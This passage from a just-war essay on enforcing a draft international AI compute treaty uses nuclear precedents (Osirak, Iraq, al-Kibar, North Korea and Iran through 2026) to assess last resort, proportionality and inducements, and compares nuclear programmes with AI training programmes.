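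Enforcing states can often avoid choosing between early force and risky delay by asking the suspect to switch off its chips. Article VII of the draft treaty requires this at declared facilities whenever inspectors can't verify what the hardware is doing. Extending the requirement to suspected sites would pause any work on the chips while the two sides argued about access. An innocent project would lose some time and money but could resume afterwards. Switching off the chips also reveals far fewer secrets than an inspection, so refusing to do it is more suspicious than refusing an inspection, unless the same chips run a hospital's records or a bank's payments.

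### Offering acceptable terms first

An offer that would persuade a government to stop is less harmful than force, so the last-resort condition requires making that offer first. Fairness is another reason to make it, because a country that gives up advanced AI accepts a real loss for everyone's safety, and the countries that demand this should help make up the loss.

Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure as benefits of joining their proposed agreement. Parties could make and own AI chips under supervision and continue to use existing models. As a precedent for helping researchers who lose their work, they point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful employment. These are sensible inducements, and paying several thousand researchers would cost far less than a war.

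Fabre's discussion of foreign aid suggests that whether it is fair to make such benefits conditional depends on whether people are already entitled to them. Hecht explains that, for Fabre, rich countries owe the poor some of their resources, so conditions on aid look like conditions on returning someone's property. Fabre still allows conditions that require a government to respect its own citizens' rights. She also thinks donors should defer to recipients when people reasonably disagree about which policies would best fulfil the recipients' rights.

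A poor country's citizens may be owed access to an AI system that diagnoses disease, whatever their government does. The draft denies chips to non-parties but would let them rent monitored chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues suggest that this access could also be withdrawn. Access for medical uses should remain, because withdrawing it would hurt patients much more than it would hinder a secret training project.

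A common objection to inducements is that they reward bad behaviour: if the coalition pays a country to abandon an illegal training run, other countries have a reason to start one. The coalition can reduce this danger by making the same offer to every country that stays under the cap, before anyone has broken the rules. The coalition also has no duty to meet every demand. It can refuse to hand over a neighbour's territory in return for a government switching off its chips without denying that government acceptable terms. But it does deny a government acceptable terms if it tells it to shut down its largest data centres while its rivals keep training bigger models.

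## The case histories of Iraq, Syria and North Korea

Governments have faced a similar choice when deciding whether to destroy a nuclear facility because of what it might produce years later. A country can get the material for a nuclear bomb in two ways. It can run a reactor, which turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium chemically. Or it can enrich uranium, usually in centrifuges, until most of it is the rare form that sustains an explosion. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most members promise not to build nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, often with the same equipment a weapons programme would need. Iraq, Syria and North Korea had all joined by the time other governments began to suspect them.

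### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, later known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, so Israel had reason to be suspicious. It was much less clear that this reactor could supply the material for a bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), compares estimates of how much plutonium it could have made each year. The CIA estimated about 1 kg, the Iraqis 2 kg, the French 4 kg and the Israelis 8 kg. If a bomb takes 5 kg, Iraq would have needed between eight months and five years to make enough for one.

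Diverting plutonium from Iraq's Osirak reactor would have been hard to hide. French technicians worked at the site all the time, and Reiter reports that diverting enough plutonium for a single weapon would have required about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods. It would also have used extra fuel, which only France was supplying. Critics of the inspections replied that Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid. But some French technicians stayed throughout, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

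Israel first tried to persuade France and the United States to stop the project, then turned to sabotage when that failed. In 1979 its agents bombed the reactor core while it was awaiting shipment in France, but only damaged it, according to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (2025). They may also have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq. Another option was a new French fuel that would run the reactor but was of little use for weapons. France wanted Iraq to accept it, but held firm only after Israel bombed the reactor in 1981, so nobody knows whether it would have done so without the attack.

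On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the unfinished reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government had decided on the attack alone. Twelve days later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* condemned it as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted for the resolution. It also called the attack a serious threat to the whole inspection system, because Iraq had accepted inspectors and the IAEA had testified that the arrangements were working. The Council imposed no penalty on Israel. The same problem would arise under any treaty that relies on inspections, because if inspected countries are bombed anyway, others have less reason to let inspectors in.

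Many people later saw the attack as a success. Bill Clinton said that it had kept Saddam from developing nuclear power. But *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, although it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route. According to figures that Reiter cites, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist from prison to work on it. Iraq stayed in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak, while the new programme went ahead out of their sight.

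The researcher Jeremy Tamsett makes the most careful case that the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb. He argues that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into enriching uranium, which proved so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter replies that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that by 1991 Iraqi scientists still hadn't solved several weapon design problems that would have delayed either a plutonium or a uranium bomb.

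Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak probably made an Iraqi bomb harder to get in the 1980s and more likely in the 1990s. Iraq's chief nuclear scientist expected to have enough enriched uranium for one weapon by 1993 or 1994. The war over Kuwait stopped him, but nobody in Israel could have counted on that war in 1981. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains that the political scientist Scott Silverstone uses Osirak as an example of what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

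Saddam's ambitions give Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak a stronger claim to just cause than critics sometimes allow. He said publicly that year that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel (FPRI's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb*, 2011). But Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, conclude that his main aims were offensive and that he hoped a nuclear balance with Israel would let him start a bloody conventional war. The attack was still clearly preventive, because Iraq had no bomb and Osirak was not yet running. It killed few people and did not start a war, so it looks proportionate if one ignores the larger programme that followed. Israel acted solely on its own authority, and the attack probably was not a last resort, since France still controlled the fuel.

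### Disarmament and invasion in Iraq

In 1991 a coalition authorised by the UN Security Council drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under UN inspection, and sanctions would continue until it did. In late 1990 American analysts had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear bomb before the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated programme. Soon after the ceasefire, inspectors found that the analysts had missed most of the programme, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to the US president.

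Inspection then worked better than almost anyone outside Iraq realised. The fullest evidence comes from the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after 2003 and questioned its captured leaders. *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and the findings published with it conclude that Saddam at first tried to hide the nuclear programme, but aggressive inspections forced him to admit it and to surrender or destroy its components. He ended it in 1991, and Iraq's ability to restart it decayed from then on. The group also judged that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons that year.

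This success was partly coerced. Saddam accepted inspectors because he had lost a war, and he sometimes cooperated with them because he badly wanted the sanctions lifted. Ordinary Iraqis suffered greatly under those sanctions, though probably less than people believed in the 1990s. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued that Saddam's government had manipulated the survey behind the most famous estimate, that half a million children had died.

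In December 1998, after the chief inspector reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the United States and Britain bombed Iraqi military and weapons sites for four days. They said earlier resolutions authorised the strikes, which Russia and China disputed. The inspectors had left just before the bombing and did not return for four years. The bombing could not set back a nuclear programme, because Iraq no longer had one, but it deprived other governments of their best source of information. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq bought more missile technology after the inspectors left.

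By October 2002 American agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission attributes this error partly to the agencies' failure to detect a real programme in 1990, which led analysts to assume that Iraq was hiding another and to demand proof that it was not. When Iraq said that some aluminium tubes were for rockets, analysts treated this as a cover story, although the tubes matched those in rockets that Iraq had already declared. Most of the evidence for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, who had made it up. The president's daily briefings repeated reports from the same sources, which made the repeated reports look like confirmation.

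The presumption about motive in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would put something similar into law. The Iraq analysts at least started from a reasonable guess about Saddam's history, but still ended up with a theory that almost no evidence could have disproved.

Inspectors returned in November 2002. They found no weapons programme, but they did find missiles that broke the UN's range limit, and Iraq was destroying these when the inspectors had to leave in March 2003. The United States and Britain then invaded, after failing to win the Security Council's support for a new resolution. The invasion had several motives, but a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that the main American one was to prevent Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. If that is right, the United States went to war mainly to enforce a nuclear limit that Iraq was already obeying.

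According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam behaved as if he had something to hide because he wanted to look strong to deter enemies at home and abroad, and his officials regarded Iran as the main enemy. So a government may destroy its weapons and still not want its neighbours to know. The same could be true of a country that had stopped a military AI project.

Defenders of the invasion can point out that Saddam still wanted weapons. Senior Iraqis expected him to restart the nuclear programme once sanctions ended, and by 2001 sanctions were breaking down. His government had raised more than $11 billion in illicit income since the early 1990s. These were good reasons to repair the sanctions and keep inspectors in the country, but they can't justify an invasion while inspectors were at work and Iraq was destroying missiles.

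The war and the violence that followed were catastrophic. Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles reports of individual deaths, has recorded roughly 200,000 civilians killed since 2003. Using a household survey, Amy Hagopian and colleagues estimated in 2013 that there had been around 460,000 excess deaths by mid-2011. Almost 4,500 American soldiers died. The invasion removed a brutal dictator, but there was no nuclear programme to remove. It failed the tests of last resort and proportionality, and also that of just cause if its aim was disarmament.

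### Al-Kibar, 2007

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the desert of Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. Israel and the United States had photographs from inside the building that appeared to show a nearly finished reactor. It resembled the reactor at Yongbyon that North Korea used to make plutonium, and American officials said North Koreans had helped build it. The reactor did not yet contain fuel.

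Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the site. President George W. Bush later wrote that he refused because his intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. They had found no plant for separating plutonium. Bush proposed to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it, with force in reserve. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, thought this too slow and ordered the strike himself. Waiting was risky because bombing a reactor after it starts up can scatter radioactive material.

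Almost nobody protested Israel's attack on Syria. Syria complained about the intrusion but denied that the target was nuclear, Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack for over ten years, and the Security Council passed no resolution. Syria reported no casualties, and nobody has confirmed later press reports that North Korean workers died. Israel's silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate, which probably helped to prevent a war, but it also meant that Israel did not have to justify the attack to anyone.

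Syria cleared the site within weeks and claimed that the building had been for missiles. IAEA inspectors could not visit until June 2008, when they found particles of processed uranium. They also worked out that the site's pumps could have cooled a reactor of the suspected size, though a missile building would not have needed them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The agency's director-general expressed regret that nobody had given it the information in time and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts. Its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

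The case went no further until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited the inspectors back. In September 2026 the IAEA confirmed that Syria had been building an undeclared reactor, and reported a fuel fabrication plant and a storage site (ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026)). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that a reactor of this type was "very efficient" at producing material for weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). Investigators had found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, most of it made into reactor fuel (Murphy, 2026).

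Israel was therefore right about the reactor, though nineteen years passed before an independent body said so with confidence. The strike also left the fuel in Syria, where it remained undeclared through a long civil war. Assad never let inspectors into the three other sites the IAEA asked to see.

Of these cases, Israel's bombing of the Syrian reactor at Al-Kibar best supports preventive force. The evidence was good, the building had no obvious civilian use, few or no people died, no war followed, and there is no sign that Syria ever rebuilt the reactor. Two criteria remain in doubt, because nobody but Israel approved the attack and Israel never gave inspectors the chance to confront Syria. Exposing the reactor might have stopped the project, since Syria would have found it hard to finish with everyone watching. But Assad might instead have loaded the fuel and dared Israel to bomb the reactor.

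### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and it refused their request to examine two waste sites. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In the spring of 1994 it began removing spent fuel from the Yongbyon reactor. The fuel held enough plutonium for about five bombs, and the CIA thought North Korea might already have enough for one or two.

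The Clinton administration considered destroying the Yongbyon complex, but North Korea might have responded by attacking the South. Seoul, a city of about ten million people, lies within range of artillery north of the border. According to *The Two Koreas*, a history by the journalist Don Oberdorfer, American commanders estimated that the first 90 days of a war would leave 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers dead or wounded, in addition to civilian casualties. Reiter quotes General Gary Luck, who commanded the American forces in South Korea, as warning that after an attack like the one on Osirak the North Koreans "will be coming south". South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, later said he had told Clinton that he opposed a strike. His objection deserved a great deal of weight because most of the dead would have been his own people.

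While Clinton's advisers were discussing reinforcements, former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and came back with North Korea's offer to freeze the programme. That led to the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea shut down the reactor and let inspectors monitor it, and in exchange a group of countries led by the United States promised heavy fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons. The freeze on plutonium production lasted eight years, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors it had been building.

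But both sides were slow to fulfil their commitments, and North Korea had secretly begun pursuing uranium enrichment. When the United States accused it of this in 2002, the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Five days later the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1718, which demanded an end to testing and imposed sanctions, but did not authorise force. Five more tests followed between 2009 and 2017. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

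Restraint, diplomacy and sanctions failed to keep the bomb from North Korea, but it doesn't follow that Clinton should have attacked. Suppose a strike had a 30% chance of starting a war that killed 500,000 people, which is 150,000 expected deaths. Suppose also that the strike was meant to prevent a later nuclear attack that would kill two million. Even if causing a death counted no more than failing to prevent one, the strike would have had to cut the chance of that attack by at least 7.5 percentage points to be proportionate. If causing a death counted twenty times as much, even a strike that was certain to prevent the attack would have been disproportionate. Success was never close to certain, because a strike couldn't have destroyed plutonium whose location was unknown.

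The decision not to strike North Korea in 1994 has had bad consequences. If American intelligence was right, North Korea went on to help Syria build the reactor at al-Kibar. Now that it has nuclear weapons, it can also threaten its neighbours at less risk to itself, and it might still use those weapons. But the decision was right on the evidence available in 1994, because diplomacy had not yet failed and South Koreans would have borne most of the risk of a war their president opposed. Even a future North Korean nuclear attack would not show that a strike was justified on that evidence.

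North Korea was much closer to a bomb than Iraq or Syria, yet it escaped attack because it could have devastated Seoul. A government that wants to break a limit could reasonably conclude that it should first acquire the means to retaliate.

### Judging with hindsight

The case histories show how the "last resort" criterion, which looks clear on paper, can fail in practice. Inspections were under way at Osirak and in Iraq in 2003 when the attacks began, and nobody had told inspectors about al-Kibar before it was bombed. The attacking governments chose not to rely on inspections because they distrusted inspectors or thought that asking questions would give the target time. Enforcers of an AI treaty would have the same reasons to bypass inspection, which is an argument for requiring them to request one before using force.

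American agencies underestimated Iraq's weapons programs in 1990, and that error led them to overestimate the programs in 2002. A government's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. The United States, which was wrong about Iraq in 2003, was at least as sure as Israel, which was right about Syria's reactor in 2007.

We cannot know from these cases what would have happened otherwise, and people generally assume whichever alternative history suits them. If Saddam had stayed out of Kuwait, he might well have had a bomb by the late 1990s, and Osirak might now be the standard example of a strike that backfired. Defenders of Israel's attack on al-Kibar stress that the reactor would otherwise have stood in territory the Islamic State later seized, but Syria might equally have given it up in a deal before then.

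There are also very few cases. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief, counts arguably only three narrowly aimed attacks on nuclear facilities up to 2011: Osirak, al-Kibar and the wartime sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway. Many decisions not to attack get less attention. The United States considered striking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War and did not. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and has never used one in war. (Iran, which Israel and the United States have attacked more recently, needs separate treatment.)

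### Nuclear and compute programmes compared

A compute programme here means the chips, data centres and staff that train large AI models. It differs from a nuclear programme in several ways that matter for enforcement.

| | Nuclear programme | Compute programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian use of the same facility | Varies: a research reactor has plenty, al-Kibar had little or none | Nearly always, since the same chips also run ordinary services |
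| Copying the result | Every bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them |
| Visibility | Governments can disguise buildings, but uranium leaves traces | Large data centres are conspicuous, but what the chips are doing is not |
| Speed | Usually years | Weeks or months once the chips are in place |
| The harm people fear | Mostly a deliberate attack | Mostly an accident, for those who fear extinction |

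A suspicious data centre will usually be more like Osirak than al-Kibar. It will have a legitimate purpose, and an enforcer will have to argue about what its owners might do with it. The French fuel suggests that supplying equipment suited to civilian work but poorly suited to prohibited work would be a better remedy than bombing. Scher and colleagues want chips with tamper-resistant mechanisms that would help with this, but engineers still have to develop the mechanisms and would have to build them into the chips before sale. A chip supplier would also have less leverage after the sale than France had, because France could threaten to withhold the next delivery of fuel, while a country that already has its chips needs mainly electricity and spare parts.

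Because weights are easy to copy, an attack on a finished model is likely to achieve much less than an attack on a finished reactor. After the 1981 attack, Iraq still had its scientists and some enriched uranium from France, but ten years later it had yet to produce enough for a bomb. If a developer has stored a second copy of the weights elsewhere, destroying the data centre destroys only the computers. An enforcer therefore has a reason to act before training ends, when it knows least about what the model can do, much as Israel wanted to act before fuel went into al-Kibar.

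The lesson about telling inspectors before attacking applies even more strongly to AI. Nine months after the bombing of al-Kibar, and after Syria had removed the debris, uranium in the soil still pointed to a reactor. A training run leaves no such residue, and an attack could destroy the best evidence of it, which is in the operator's records. Daley points out that a treaty could require data centres to produce logs of how their chips have been used, and that future chips might prove this cryptographically without revealing the details of the training. These arrangements would have to be in place before a crisis.

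The case for patience is weaker for AI. The 1994 agreement with North Korea froze plutonium production and left years to negotiate. A compute cap would leave less time, because algorithms keep improving. Each year they need roughly a third as much compute to reach the same capability, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same. Experts' estimates for Osirak differed by a factor of eight, but they all knew what a few kilograms of plutonium could do. Nobody knows nearly as well what a model trained with a given number of FLOP could do, and AI researchers still disagree about it.

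The most important difference is that the world could fall back on deterrence when restraint failed in North Korea. Kim Jong Un has had nuclear weapons since he took power in 2011 and has not used them, presumably because he wants to survive. Threats of retaliation can't prevent an accident, and they would not restrain a superintelligence that nobody controls. If a training run were likely to produce one, the case for holding back would be much weaker than it was with North Korea in 1994, although the danger of war would still count against a strike.

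The same difference also makes persuasion more promising. Saddam knew what a bomb would do and wanted it for that reason. A government whose own AI project might kill its citizens has a strong reason to stop, provided it believes the warning and trusts its rivals to stop too. That trust may be hard to get. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that neither could win, and that governments may not accept this about AI if they think the first to succeed will stay ahead for good. Evidence about accidents alone is unlikely to persuade such a government to stop racing. It would also need a credible assurance that nobody else will succeed first, which bombing a rival's data centre cannot provide.

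## The case history of Iran up to 2026

Over twenty years, governments tried nearly every measure on the draft AI treaty's ladder against Iran's nuclear programme, then went beyond it to a general war. They also made an agreement that limited the programme for several years without bombing.

### Sanctions and Stuxnet

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said the plant would make fuel for power stations. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had also run a secret weapons project, but had stopped it in 2003.

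About seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are the rare kind that a bomb needs. A plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms to raise the rare kind's share to 4%, which is enough for most power stations. Removing another 163 raises the share to 60%, and removing only four more raises it to 90%, the usual level for weapons. A country with a stock of uranium enriched to 60% has therefore done nearly all the enrichment a bomb requires.

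The UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium in July 2006 and imposed sanctions that December after Iran did not comply. It added three more rounds of sanctions by June 2010, but Iran kept installing centrifuges.

Meanwhile, Stuxnet, a malicious computer program, was damaging the centrifuges at Natanz. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted making it. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. According to the New York Times, officials in the Obama administration thought it had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the effect was much smaller, noting that Iran's output of enriched uranium had grown during the same period.

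Of all the forceful measures against Iran, Stuxnet is the easiest to defend. Iran was defying a binding Security Council order, and the sabotage caused no known deaths and started no war. It infected around 100,000 computers but did little harm to most of them. The case for it is weakest on authority, because the Council had approved sanctions but not sabotage. Stuxnet also achieved little, if Barzashka is right.

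The killing of at least four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012, which Iran blamed on Israel, is much harder to defend. A scientist who knowingly helps an aggressor build a bomb may be morally liable to attack. But American agencies believed Iran had stopped trying to build one, and Iran had thousands of other scientists.

### The 2015 deal and the American withdrawal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its centrifuges, its stock of uranium and its level of enrichment. In return, the others lifted many of their sanctions. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. IAEA inspectors confirmed these steps in January 2016 and later reported repeatedly that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

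The deal also kept permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions. Any party could complain to the Council that another was seriously failing to comply, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back. An AI treaty could use the same procedure for sanctions, but using it for air strikes would be dangerous because one permanent member could then start a war.

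Critics of the deal pointed out that its main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years and that it did not cover missiles. In 2018 Israel revealed records its agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. The records showed that Iran had lied about its past weapons work. These were good reasons to seek a longer agreement, but there was time to negotiate one while the limits still held. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

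Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then broke them one after another. It enriched uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. The next table compares the deal's limits with the state of Iran's nuclear program on the day Israel attacked in 2025, and with what outsiders knew about it in November 2026.

| | Limit under the deal | 13 June 2025 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
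| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 60% | Unknown |
| Total enriched uranium | About 200 kg | About 9,900 kg | Unknown |
| Uranium at 60% | None | 440.9 kg | Unknown |
| Time to enrich enough for one bomb | At least a year | Probably under a week | Unknown |
| Inspectors' access | Daily access to enrichment plants, and checks on centrifuge production | Declared nuclear sites, but not centrifuge workshops | One power station in the latest quarter |

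The American withdrawal does not excuse everything Iran did next, because Iran had no convincing civilian need for so much uranium enriched to 60%. But the withdrawal weakened the main appeal of a clear limit, which is that a government can be safe by staying below it. Iran stayed below the limit and faced severe sanctions anyway. If a founder of an AI treaty punished a country that had kept to the compute limit, other members would have less reason to give up their chips.

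### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. The visit never took place because Israel started bombing Iran that day, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet on 15 June.

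The United States joined the attack on 22 June, bombing Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Iran responded by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025) called this response "largely symbolic", and a ceasefire followed. Iran's government counted 1,062 dead, 276 of them civilians. HRANA, a human rights group based in the United States, counted 1,190, including at least 436 civilians. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

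Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment plants. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while the director of the CIA said some facilities would take years to rebuild. The Pentagon later settled on an estimate of up to two years. Much of the disagreement was about what to measure. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating, but Iran has never said what happened to its highly enriched uranium (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). An attacker can verify from the air that it has wrecked a building, but not that it has destroyed metal canisters of uranium weighing a few hundred kilograms.

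Defenders of the strikes have a serious case. Iran's leaders had called for Israel's disappearance, given weapons to groups that attacked it, and fired missiles at it in April and October 2024. Iran also had enough uranium enriched to 60% for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further. Luban's narrow exception for preventive war applies to states with a militaristic government, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it and a growing capacity to do so again. Iran arguably met all four conditions. Israel had also recently crippled Iran's air defences, so a later attack might have been harder and killed more people.

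The lawyers Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany suggested assessing Israel's attack as part of an armed conflict under way since 2024. On that view, Israel did not need to show that a new Iranian attack was imminent, though its use of force still had to be necessary and proportionate. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic concluded that the attack was illegal even on a broad reading of anticipatory self-defence, because there was little evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb and use it. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building one. According to CNN, they thought Iran was up to three years from being able to make one and deliver it to a target.

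The existing conflict gave Israel a better claim to just cause than it had against Iraq in 1981. But the threat from an Iranian bomb was not imminent, and the attack fails the test of last resort. Inspectors were about to visit the new plant and diplomats were about to meet. If Israel had waited a week, it would have lost some surprise, but Iran was very unlikely to have gained a usable weapon. Iran's weak air defences were a reason to think that June was the easiest time to attack, but not that it was the last chance to prevent a bomb.

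The United States had a further problem, because it had abandoned the agreement that kept Iran's uranium enrichment below 4%. This doesn't settle whether it could justifiably use force in 2025. Someone who carelessly starts a fire may still break down a neighbour's door to put it out, but he shares the blame for the broken door and should pay for much of the damage. Likewise, a government that has wrecked a working agreement should accept more risk and a greater burden in trying to restore it before killing anyone.

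Iran's parliament responded by voting to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Its speaker complained that the agency had refused "to even marginally condemn" the attack, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Before the war, inspectors knew the size of Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium to within a kilogram, but they have not been able to check it since.

### The return of UN sanctions

Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 deal's procedure to bring back UN sanctions in September 2025. Russia and China objected but could not stop them. The United States had tried to use the same procedure in 2020, but nearly every member of the Security Council said the US had given up that right by leaving the deal.

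The sanctions therefore came back three months after the bombing, although the principle of last resort requires trying sanctions before force. They also hurt people who had no say in the nuclear programme. Iran's currency fell, and the prices of meat and rice rose. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called the currency's collapse in December the "grand culmination" of American policy. Iranians protested in large numbers, and in January 2026 the security forces killed thousands of them.

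### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva in February 2026 and agreed to continue talks. Two days later, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked targets across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026) reports that they called the attack "pre-emptive". But the case for an imminent nuclear threat was weaker than it had been in June 2025, because Iran's known enrichment plants were in ruins, as Trump had been saying for months.

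The United States had hit "more than 13,000 targets" by 6 April, according to The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026). HRANA had documented 3,636 deaths in Iran by 7 April, including 1,701 civilians, of whom at least 254 were children. On the first day of the war, an American missile strike on a primary school in Minab killed 156 people, 120 of them pupils. A UN fact-finding mission said in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes in that strike and a second one. The White House dismissed the mission's findings.

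Iran attacked American bases and Gulf states and blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for the region's oil, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. Fighting spread to Lebanon and later intensified in Yemen. The lowest count of deaths across the region is now about 9,000. A planner who looked only at Iran's symbolic reply in June 2025 would have badly underestimated the danger of attacking again. Iran's leaders could show restraint when the Americans were bombing three nuclear sites, but they had much less reason to do so once their own survival was at stake.

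The stated aims had grown by 2026. After the 2025 strikes, the acting American envoy told the Security Council that they had fulfilled a "narrow" objective (The Irish Times, *World leaders call for diplomacy as shaky Israel-Iran ceasefire takes hold*, 2025). Israel's aims were already broader, since it also bombed the state broadcaster and Evin prison in Tehran. In 2026 Trump urged Iranians to take over their government, and in late March he said he would prefer to take Iran's oil. Article XII lists both regime change and resource extraction as forbidden pretexts.

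In the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan argues that the war was illegal because Iran was not attacking either country, the Security Council had not authorised force, and trying to overthrow a government by force is itself illegal. He also argues that if a state may attack because it alone judges that another might one day develop a dangerous capability, no country with a powerful neighbour is safe. This objection applies to Article XII too, though a numerical compute limit would at least give others something to check. Khachatryan also cites American testimony that Iran was not building a weapon, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because it dates from March 2025, before inspectors lost track of the uranium.

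That missing uranium is the best argument for the 2026 war. Iran had kept inspectors away from the bombed sites for eight months and would not account for material that could make about ten bombs. Australia's prime minister supported the strikes as a way to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The Iranian government had also just killed thousands of its own citizens, which provided a humanitarian argument of a kind that Fabre's theory sometimes allows. Khachatryan accepts that the repression was serious, but denies that it entitles any single state to invade or bomb.

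Neither argument is enough to justify the war. Bombing could not find the uranium, and the negotiations that might have found it were still going on. In June, more than three months into the war, Trump was again talking about working with Iran to retrieve and destroy it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Will Work With Iran To Retrieve, Destroy Its Enriched Uranium* (2026). The war also killed many of the people it was supposed to rescue and left the same system in power under Khamenei's son. It fails the tests of last resort and proportionality, and it passes the test of right intention only if one ignores much of what the leaders who waged it said.

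### The position in December 2026

A ceasefire began in April, and the United States then blockaded Iran's ports. In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, but Trump declared the ceasefire over within weeks (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026). In September negotiators discussed a phased deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and lift the blockade (The Straits Times, *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz*, 2026), but they have not concluded one.

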